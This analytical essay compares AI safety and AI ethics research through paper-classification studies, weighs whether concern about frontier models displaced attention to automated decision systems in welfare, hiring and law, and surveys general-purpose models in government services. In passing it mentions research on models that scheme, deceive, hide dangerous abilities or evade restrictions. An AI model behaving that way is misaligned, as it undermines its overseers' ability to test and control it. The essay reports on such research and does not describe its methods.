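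A second DeepSeek model then analyzed the 8,374 papers in those two classes more closely. It discarded those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It assigned each remaining paper a main topic and recorded its methods, its evidence and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people.

The number of accepted safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. The two groups relied on different evidence.

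| Feature of the paper | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that all three of their predictions held.

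Researchers in both fields should worry about how rarely their work uses evidence from deployed systems. Roughly 17 safety papers and 203 ethics papers used such evidence, so about 97 per cent of the research in the two groups did not. Ethics researchers used it much more often than safety researchers, but a typical ethics paper at these conferences still measured a model or a dataset. Readers would find little in either group about what happens after a welfare office flags a claimant.

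### Few papers on catastrophe, and few on government

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in this collection, or 1.3 per cent, had a main topic that Silva and Oduro treat as catastrophic risk, although critics often describe AI safety as a field preoccupied with the end of humanity. Fourteen of the 28 were about models that scheme or deceive, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about controlling models that might work against their developers, and one about biological risk.

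Most of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability (761), attacking models to find their weaknesses (422) or training models to behave as intended (398). Some of this research may help to prevent a disaster. A method for detecting deception inside a model, for example, would probably count as interpretability, whatever risk its author was worried about. But anyone who treats all the papers as preparation for catastrophe exaggerates as much as the critics do.

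Silva and Oduro argue that developers' frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations then shape which research can be funded and published. Their own numbers fit this argument poorly. If the frameworks set the agenda for conferences, tests for dangerous capabilities and work on biological risk should be common, but together they account for only 12 papers. The frameworks may have more influence on research that developers and government institutes publish themselves, which the collection leaves out. It also leaves out preprints, workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new capability test might well appear. The count of 28 papers is therefore a poor measure of all research on catastrophic risk, though it is a fair one of the main conference programmes.

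The ethics papers also offer little evidence that ethics researchers are studying the systems governments use. Only 25 of the 4,226, or 0.6 per cent, had public-sector AI as their main topic. The number with some relevance to government must be higher, because the published counts give each paper only one main topic. A paper on racial bias in a benefits score, for example, could easily have been counted among the 883 papers on allocative fairness, which concerns who receives opportunities and resources.

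But the most relevant topics together account for only 211 of the ethics papers, or 5 per cent, compared with 949 on privacy alone. There were 70 papers on contesting decisions, 31 on explanations for the people affected, 67 on audits of algorithms for bias and other faults, 18 on discrimination and rights law, and 25 on the public sector.

A researcher studying Robodebt would have had trouble getting a paper into a machine-learning conference, because Robodebt was a rules-based system that did not use machine learning. The choice of conferences therefore excluded most rules-based systems before a language model processed any abstracts.

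### How much of the split did the definition create?

Some of Silva and Oduro's results are circular because they chose the narrow definition of safety. Their instructions were to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the researchers studied it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They also defined ethics as research on harm to people, so ethics papers were bound to mention such harm more often than safety papers.

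The coding rule for harm widened the gap further, because an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper on preventing a model from helping to start a pandemic could therefore fall among the 89 per cent of safety papers without any "social harm". The 11 per cent figure is best read as the share of safety papers that mention the kinds of harm ethics researchers usually study.

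The definition may also have exaggerated the growth of safety research. The rules counted making a narrow image classifier resistant to attack as reliability, but counted the same work on a language model as safety. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers in 2020 to attacking chatbots in 2025 would have moved into AI safety while studying the same question. Consistent with this, work on attacking and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent of safety papers over the period, as chatbots spread. The 13-fold rise in safety research's share is too large to dismiss as relabelling, but nobody has measured how much of it relabelling explains.

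Silva and Oduro recognised the circularity and offered three measures that they say do not depend on the class label:

- how often safety papers mention race at all
- whether abstracts describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics
- where researchers publish papers that focus on race

The place of publication is the most convincing of these because it is a public fact rather than a model's output. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences and 30 at the four machine-learning conferences, although the ethics conferences published only 2.5 per cent of the collection.

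The vocabulary measure is nearly as good. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in safety terms or in both vocabularies. However, the model that classified the vocabulary had access to whether each paper had already been sorted into safety or ethics, which may have influenced its classifications. The count of safety papers that mention race is weaker, because the sorting rules had already moved most research on social bias out of the safety group. None of the three measures covers benefits offices or employers, so they support the argument about race much better than a general claim about systems in use.

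Coding by language model adds a different kind of uncertainty. Silva and Oduro had a second model, Google's Gemma, repeat the work on samples. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for luck. If two coders agree on a share p of the papers and would agree on a share c by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The two models agreed on 85 per cent of papers both about whether the abstract mentioned social harm and about whether safety or ethics was more than a side issue. The kappas were 0.70 for social harm and 0.46 for the side-issue question, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. These scores imply that chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement on social harm but 72 per cent on the side-issue question, because most papers passed that test. The totals of 2,182 and 4,226 are therefore less reliable than the shares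 of papers that mention harm.

Errors of this size could not close the gap between 11 and 78 per cent, but they matter more for the small counts. If 1 per cent of the other safety papers belonged under catastrophic risk, the number in that category would rise from 28 to about 50, which is still only 2.3 per cent of the total.

One of the two researchers also checked 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96. Nobody checked whether both models had made the same mistake on papers where they agreed. An abstract covers only part of a paper, so a safety paper that discusses discrimination only in its later pages is counted as not discussing it.

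### Two studies with wider definitions

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) started from the words researchers use. To find the 383 papers in their review, they searched two large indexes for AI terms combined with "safe", "robust" or "align" and their variants, and added papers connected to 11 influential works. They kept only papers clearly motivated by making AI safe, and sorted them into eight types of risk.

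The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images that make a classifier fail. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. Silva and Oduro would have classed much of the largest group as reliability research rather than safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's view that the field continues ordinary safety engineering is correct under their own definition of AI safety.

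Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search ended before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro found. They also excluded papers whose findings applied only to one very particular use, and their search terms did not include "fair" or "bias". An investigation of one city's fraud score could have been left out for both reasons. Their wide definition covers a great deal of engineering but not many automated decision systems.

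Roytburg and Miller set out to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and selected those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Their safety keywords included robustness, explainability, testing and validation, so safety and ethics came out almost the same size, while in *Whose Safety?* ethics is nearly twice as large as safety.

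Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two collections. The table shows how they classified the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety or ethics.

| Class in *Whose Safety?* | Roytburg and Miller's safety papers | Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 4.7% |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 9.6% |

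The two teams largely agreed about ethics but disagreed about nearly three-quarters of the safety papers. A claim such as "safety research ignores people" may therefore be true of one collection but not another. Before accepting it, a reader needs to know whether the collection includes work like testing a sepsis model in a new hospital, which many engineers would call safety but Silva and Oduro would call reliability.

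Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same type, rising to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. They call the division a schism, but it looks milder on two other measures in their paper. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists. Chains of at most five collaborations linked 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs of authors, slightly more than the 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics.

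### The case for a narrow definition

A field that includes every harm from AI may have trouble building expertise in any of them. Checking whether a model hides its abilities during a test takes machine learning skill and access to the model, while checking whether a benefits office gives claimants a fair appeal takes administrative lawyers and access to case files. A funder that invited proposals on "AI safety" in the broad sense would have to compare proposals of both kinds, and its reviewers would probably understand only one kind well.

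Frontier models may also need their own methods. Nobody can learn from an irreversible disaster by trial and error, and Stelling and colleagues point out that an advanced model, unlike a bridge or a debt calculator, might conceal a dangerous ability or get around the restrictions on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of existing risk standards had narrow AI in mind. It also warns that new practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management or may undermine it, so a separate field can discard useful knowledge along with outdated practices.

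A narrow definition also makes it easier to set a clear trigger, because a developer can test a model for dangerous advice on weapons before release but may never see how an employer uses a hiring tool. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers that calls for justice or inclusivity can be too general to translate into changes to a model.

These are good reasons to have a specialised field, but developers have made limited use of its advantages. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Their weakest areas include practices that are routine at airlines and banks and have little to do with the novelty of AI. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

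A narrow definition can also cause researchers to overlook harm from safety measures. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave better, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this work as ethics, so an engineer who reads only the safety literature could install such a filter and see fewer offensive outputs without learning that it also blocks ordinary African American English.

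Ordinary use of general-purpose models raises the same problem. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) describe speech-to-text tools that put invented treatments and racial commentary into patients' medical records. Nobody had misused the tools or lost control of a model. François and colleagues call such cases "inappropriate deployments", in which an organisation uses an immature system or misunderstands its limits. A framework with triggers only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control does not cover them.

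Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also make a political objection. If people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, those who reject predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh adds that lawmakers may become wary of anything that sounds like science fiction. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with evidence about how lawmakers or the public have reacted.

People who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense can avoid some of these problems by choosing a narrower name. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name describes the work more accurately, but anyone worried about bias in a system that scores benefit claims has to find another institution to investigate it.

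## Has attention to frontier models displaced attention to systems in use?

There is not much evidence that frontier models have generally taken attention, money or law away from systems already in use, although Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute and rule out work on bias looks like a case of this. Reading about extinction did not consistently make survey respondents care less about present harms, and foundations kept funding work on those harms. Since 2025 governments have weakened or postponed several protections against wrongful automated decisions, but mostly because a new administration opposed the rules, businesses objected to the cost, or technical standards were late. The evidence of displacement is stronger for the Bletchley summit, which gave frontier risks most of its agenda, and for the European Union's original timetable, which deliberately put general-purpose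 models first.

### What displacement would require

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention from the existing ones. She is right only if the total amount of resources and attention is roughly fixed, at least for a while, and giving more to hypothetical harms causes existing harms to get less.

Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 100 hours of hearings a year, with 40 on automated decisions, 10 on frontier models and 50 on everything else. After a frightening incident, it spends 30 hours on frontier models. Automated decisions still get 40 hours if the extra 20 come out of hearings on another subject, such as broadband, or if the committee sits for longer.

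Comparing the hours before and after can mislead. Perhaps hearings on automated decisions rose from 40 to 45 hours, but would have risen to 55 if nobody had worried about frontier models. Let D₀ be the hours they would have had, D₁ the hours they got and ΔF the rise in frontier hours. The rate of displacement is then

(D₀ − D₁) / ΔF = (55 − 45) / 20 = 0.5

so each extra frontier hour cost automated decisions half an hour, even though their total went up. A negative rate would mean that frontier concern had brought them more attention. Nobody can observe D₀, which is why both sides can look at the same history and claim to be right.

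Hype about AI and worry about extinction may share a cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the distraction argument. It suggests that ChatGPT drew investment into generative AI, which then made more people worry about extinction, rather than the worry creating the hype.

Protections against wrongful automated decisions could shrink because of concern about frontier models, lobbying or a change of government, and the evidence would differ in each case. If concern about frontier models is displacing attention to older systems, rules on frontier developers should grow while these protections shrink, and officials should be moving staff or time from older systems to frontier models. A government that dislikes regulation would cut both sets of rules. Lobbyists would target the rules that cost their clients most, and the politicians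 who gave way would cite costs.

### Can people worry about both?

The best experiments on this question tested members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

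As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first survey they rose by 0.18. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

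One result suggests some displacement. In the second survey, the extinction headlines lowered people's rating of how much impact immediate harms would have by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third survey, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. The unweighted average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points. The paper's title is therefore slightly too strong, since the impact ratings are compatible with a small loss of concern as well as with none.

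A more serious limitation is that participants did not have to divide limited resources between risks. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a minister who hires ten people to test frontier models cannot also set them to audit benefits software. The surveys also measured the effect of five headlines on one occasion, whereas legislators, editors and grant-makers see years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also interprets the result as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, while leaving open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention are diverted.

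### Searches, papers and money

Worry about extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google searches for subjects such as algorithmic bias also rose, which suggests that this worry did not crowd out interest in present harms. In search data from January 2022 onwards, after adjusting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other topics showed no clear effect. This evidence is weak because other news could have moved both sets of searches, and because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

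Researchers also kept working on ethics, whose share of papers in Silva and Oduro's collection stayed between 5 and 7 per cent while safety grew. Perhaps ethics would have grown too if safety had not, but we cannot observe that counterfactual, D₀.

Funding followed a similar pattern. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main American funders of work on present harms, made grants in 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. In October 2025 a group of foundations that again included Ford and MacArthur announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. The foundations may have spent some of this money anyway, and the figures are for announcements because payments are harder to count. Still,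 it is hard to find a funder that stopped supporting work on present harms because of frontier risk.

Marsh also notes that technology companies spent €113 million lobbying the EU in a year, while the European AI & Society Fund, a main source of grants for civil society groups working on AI, spends about €2 million annually. By these figures, campaigners are outspent more than fifty to one. But the €113 million paid for lobbying on everything the industry cares about, very little of which concerns extinction, so the figures don't establish that concern about frontier models caused the gap.

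Donors can also buy influence without diverting grants from other work. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) cites Politico's reporting that policy fellows backed by billionaires had helped steer the British and American governments towards existential risk. If so, the scarce resource was officials' time. The allegation is plausible for Britain, which went on to host the summit. It fits the United States less well, because the Biden administration's main executive order on AI dealt with discrimination at length.

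### The British institute

The British government set up its institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to study wider effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. The institute had always concentrated on frontier models, so that focus alone does not explain why the government dropped bias from the institute's work in February 2025 rather than earlier.

The politics of that month explain the new name better. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The new American administration was openly hostile to work on bias, and the British government wanted investment from AI companies. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the name as a focus on national security and crime, and said the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the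 institute gave up possible future work on bias but little of its existing work.

It had never been responsible for checking welfare software. In December 2024 the public learned that a scoring model used to vet Universal Credit claims was selecting people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The evidence was the welfare department's own analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law.

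A stronger British example comes from September 2023. While preparing for the summit, the government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that had published a long review of bias in algorithmic decisions in 2020. The timing suggests that ministers had lost interest, although the centre carried on under a new name, and in February 2024 the government said it would require departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they used. By that November, according to the Guardian, no department had registered a tool since the requirement began. There is no sign that departments neglected the register because they were busy with frontier models.

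Some of the neglect of systems in use began before the frontier debate, so it must have had another cause. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Britain, said in 2023 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the committee listed those issues as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, leaving out automated decisions about benefits.

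### A change of government in Washington

Federal policy in the United States changed much more abruptly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and told agencies to deal with algorithmic discrimination. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025. A week later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on how hiring software can break discrimination law. In April the White House replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies' own AI. The new rules kept impact assessments and human review for high-impact uses, but dropped the duty to look for and reduce discrimination.

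At first, frontier work lost from this too, whereas displacement would predict a gain. In The Progressive's opinion piece *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student worried about catastrophe criticises the same revocation, as well as proposals to cut more than 40 per cent from the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal centre that tests frontier models.

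In March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to override state laws on AI, and both camps criticized it. The Progressive objects that it would remove state protections against catastrophic risk. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, objects that it would undercut state laws protecting consumers in insurance, housing and finance. The two camps want opposite priorities but are losing to the same opponent, so a change of government explains their losses better than competition between them does.

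The administration had also explained its dislike of rules on automated decisions in December 2025, when it issued an executive order that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and said the ban might force AI models to produce false results. That is an objection to discrimination law, and it doesn't depend on concern about loss of control.

### The timetable of laws

Laws seem to offer the strongest evidence for the displacement claim, because their dates are public and the European dates have moved apart. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported the new European dates for high-risk systems. AI Law Tracker, a website for businesses, gives the starting dates in New York and Illinois.

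| Date | Duties on frontier or general-purpose developers | Duties on those who make or use decision systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin | |
| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier law takes effect | Illinois's law on AI in employment takes effect |
| 30 June 2026 | | Colorado's 2024 law was due to begin, but the state repealed it in May |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the general-purpose rules | EU high-risk duties were due to begin |
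| 30 September 2026 | | California's governor signs the law against relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Colorado's replacement law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply |
| 2 December 2027 | | EU duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | | EU duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

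American states are advancing rules on frontier models and rules on automated decision systems at roughly the same pace. In the European Union, the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models 16 months before the main duties on hiring and benefits systems start.

Part of that gap was deliberate. When the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, legislators made the rules for general-purpose models apply one year earlier than those for high-risk systems because, as the preamble explains, these models were advancing and spreading fast. The Commission's AI Office therefore had to finish guidance on general-purpose models before guidance on high-risk systems.

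The Commission gave other reasons for the later delay when it proposed it in November 2025. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, that member states had been slow to appoint authorities, and that businesses faced excessive costs. The European standards bodies writing those standards had missed an April 2025 deadline. The AI Office might have pushed them to work faster if it had not been occupied with general-purpose models, but nobody has published the staff records needed to settle this.

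California's frontier law did not stop the state from regulating automated decisions in the workplace. Governor Newsom signed the frontier law on 29 September 2025 and vetoed a bill on automated workplace decisions two weeks later, a sequence that could be mistaken for displacement. In his veto message, he objected that the bill required notices about harmless tools and said the privacy agency's new rules covered some of the same ground. He signed the revised bill a year later.

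### Why Colorado started again

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on high-risk AI, and the state repealed it before it took effect. If concern about frontier models contributed to the repeal, the long record of debate over the law should contain some evidence of it.

That record is mostly about money and liability. In a special session in August 2025, sponsors thought they had a deal to revise the law, but business and technology leaders turned against a clause on who would pay for harm, and legislators postponed the law to June 2026 instead (TSS Colorado, *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*). Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* quotes Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind the law, as saying that consumer advocates, labour and business had come together but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability".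 MacCleery puts the number of industry lobbyists at more than 150.

The replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). James Coleman, the Senate president, said in a statement from Colorado Senate Democrats that he wanted the law to be "reasonable for businesses to comply with". Rodriguez told CBS News that his first version had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". The law firm Goodwin also cites two outside pressures, the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the European delay, so the delay may have helped to weaken Colorado's law.

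Frontier risk hardly appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which lists 23 speakers at the Senate committee hearing on 5 May. They came from civil liberties and disability groups, unions, hospitals, schools, consumer organisations and business, and none represented a group concerned mainly with catastrophe. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted changes and one was neutral. The supporters included the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which suggests the bill had some value for the people it covers.

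Critics such as Kayser-Bril suspect that companies talk about future dangers to keep regulators away from present ones. In Colorado, companies did keep regulators away, but they did it with ordinary complaints about cost and legal exposure, without needing to mention superintelligence.

The complaints have continued since the governor signed the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules or to offer a grace period. Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, has challenged the act in federal court. The state adopted the rules in November 2026, but a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's expected motion to block it (Moore & Van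 Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026).

### What people have lost

Whatever the cause, people subject to automated decisions in Colorado have lost some specific protections. Under the state's 2024 law, a tenant rejected by a landlord's software in July 2026 could have appealed to a human where technically feasible. The replacement law gives a right to ask for human review only for decisions made from January 2027, and only to the extent "commercially reasonable". Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that tenants will also be able to correct false personal data, but not the software's score.

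Colorado's act may not protect claimants of public benefits. It lists essential government services among the decisions it covers, but the state's Department of Law says it does not apply to state and local governments. It also excludes fraud prevention. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports both limits. A Colorado agency that bought a copy of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, would therefore be exempt on both grounds.

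Colorado also dropped a form of audit. Its 2024 law would have required organisations to assess the impact of their high-risk systems every year and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it, but both duties have been removed. The assessments matter because the people these systems affect, such as the patients whom the American health-risk score ranked too low, rarely have the data to find a pattern of discrimination themselves. The postponement in Europe has a similar effect, since public bodies will not have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights until December 2027.

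The United States has lost enforcement capacity as well. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs used to check federal contractors for discrimination, and in 2024 it published guidance on their use of AI in hiring. In February 2025 an internal plan proposed cutting its staff from 479 to 50. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its remaining complaints based only on disparate impact. The administration behind these decisions rejects that theory of discrimination, and it was not moving the staff to work on frontier models.

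The loss of affected people's knowledge is the hardest to measure. Under Biden's rules, federal agencies had to consult affected communities about systems that could affect people's rights. The 2025 version refers instead to "end users and the public". The end user of a fraud score is usually the official who reads it. The official may know that the screen is confusing, but the claimant knows when the employer's records are wrong or a letter went to an old address.

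Concern about frontier models is partly to blame for this kind of loss. Three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. AlgoSoc complained that the guest list left out groups already suffering from harmful systems, and more than 100 civil society organisations and individuals signed a letter calling the event a missed opportunity. The British government replied, in effect, that existing international bodies and national governments were the right places to deal with wider harms.

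That reply would be more convincing if those other places had been well funded, though it has some logic, since an international summit is a better forum for a danger that crosses borders than for one country's benefits rules. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, probably would not have invited world leaders to discuss welfare software if he had not been worried about frontier models. Without that worry there might have been no summit, and so no seats for affected people to lose. But they did lose the chance to influence the institutes and reports that the summit led to.

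### Has frontier concern helped?

The EU's AI Act suggests that attention to frontier models can increase attention to systems in use. The European Commission's 2021 draft gave people no right to an explanation of a high-risk system's part in a decision about them, and did not require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The European Parliament added both in June 2023, in the same set of amendments that put duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build products like ChatGPT. Members of parliament had been pressing for stronger individual rights before ChatGPT, so they may have added these provisions anyway, but the attention to foundation models at least did not stop them.

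Biden's executive order is a similar case. Frontier risk was one of the main reasons for the order, but it also required the White House budget office to write rules for federal agencies. Those rules, issued in March 2024, gave people affected by automated decisions a right to notice and human review. Earlier statutes had called for similar guidance but had not produced it. The drawback of addressing frontier risk and agency use in one order was that both parts could be revoked at once, as they were in January 2025.

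Attention to systems in use can also spread to frontier models. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that worry about children using chatbots may lead to testing and transparency rules that also help against weapons and loss of control. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says in the article that child safety has made safety part of a conversation that was otherwise about beating China. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise suggests that addressing present concerns such as military misuse can reduce longer-term dangers. Both arguments are predictions, and the fate of a California bill backed by Weiss's group is a reason for caution. The bill would originally have required safety audits of products for children. Legislators weakened it, and Newsom still vetoed it because he thought it might amount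 to a ban.

In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) call for two separate federal laws, one on frontier models and catastrophic risk and the other on algorithmic decision tools and harm to consumers. They expect narrow bills to attract support from both parties, and see the two as complementary. Separate laws would at least make displacement easier to detect. If Congress passed the frontier law and funded its regulator but let the other bill die in committee, the record would show which members made that choice and what reasons they gave.

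## What changes when frontier models make or prepare the decisions?

Frontier models and automated decision systems stop being separate subjects when an office uses a general-purpose model to handle someone's claim. The office can still wrongly refuse people, as it could with a debt calculator, but its software can now misread a letter, answer the same question differently on different days, or take steps that nobody planned. In most uses with published results, the model prepares the decision and a person makes it, but the United Arab Emirates wants to give models a larger role.

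### Where general-purpose models are already at work

The best field evidence comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or with a voice agent built on a large language model. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The agent's interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more people were still in the job after 30 days. So a model can improve hiring for employers and applicants, at least when it asks fairly standard questions and a human makes the decision.

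The British Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. In its 2025 evaluation, the department estimated that the tool saved 23 minutes a case. But 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the department removed them from the trial. At 50,000 cases a year, that rate would produce 4,500 faulty summaries, and caseworkers who rely on the summaries to save time are badly placed to notice the faults.

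Nevada has a similar plan for unemployment benefits. In 2024 the state hired Google to build a system that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling, which a human referee can adopt or change. Officials expected some drafts to take five minutes, compared with the several hours a referee needs. Much of that saving depends on the referee reading less, so fully checking each draft would reduce it.

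Choosing what to read may be the hardest task to delegate to a model. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested models on the records of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models helped trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. If a summary leaves out an important note, it can mislead the caseworker even when every sentence in it is accurate.

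The evidence is thinnest for health insurance. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* describes class actions in Minnesota and Kentucky in which patients allege that insurers used AI to override doctors and deny care to elderly people. The software predicts how long a patient will need care, so it is closer to a scoring model than to a chatbot. In January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare's description refers to AI and machine learning in general, so it is unclear how much of the work general-purpose models do.

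National US totals have the same problem. The Nation cites an estimate by TechTonic Justice, a non-profit, that AI decides some basic aspect of life for all 92 million low-income Americans. The article also counts Michigan's rules-based fraud system as AI. The estimate may fairly measure exposure to automated decisions, but it cannot show how many of those decisions involve a general-purpose model.

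### The Emirates' two-year target

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would deliver half of its government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He said the government would measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI.

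It is less clear whether people or models will make the decisions. In a statement quoted in Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, Sheikh Mohammed said models could carry out a series of actions "without human intervention", but also that AI would "support decisions". By August, the official Huda Al Hashimi was using the phrase "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

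How radical the UAE's plan is depends on whether AI makes decisions or only assists with them. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent is achievable if it means services that AI assists, particularly simple ones with many users. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still stand in the way of fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. An agent that checks the size of a passport photograph and an agent that refuses a pension could each count as one service towards the target.

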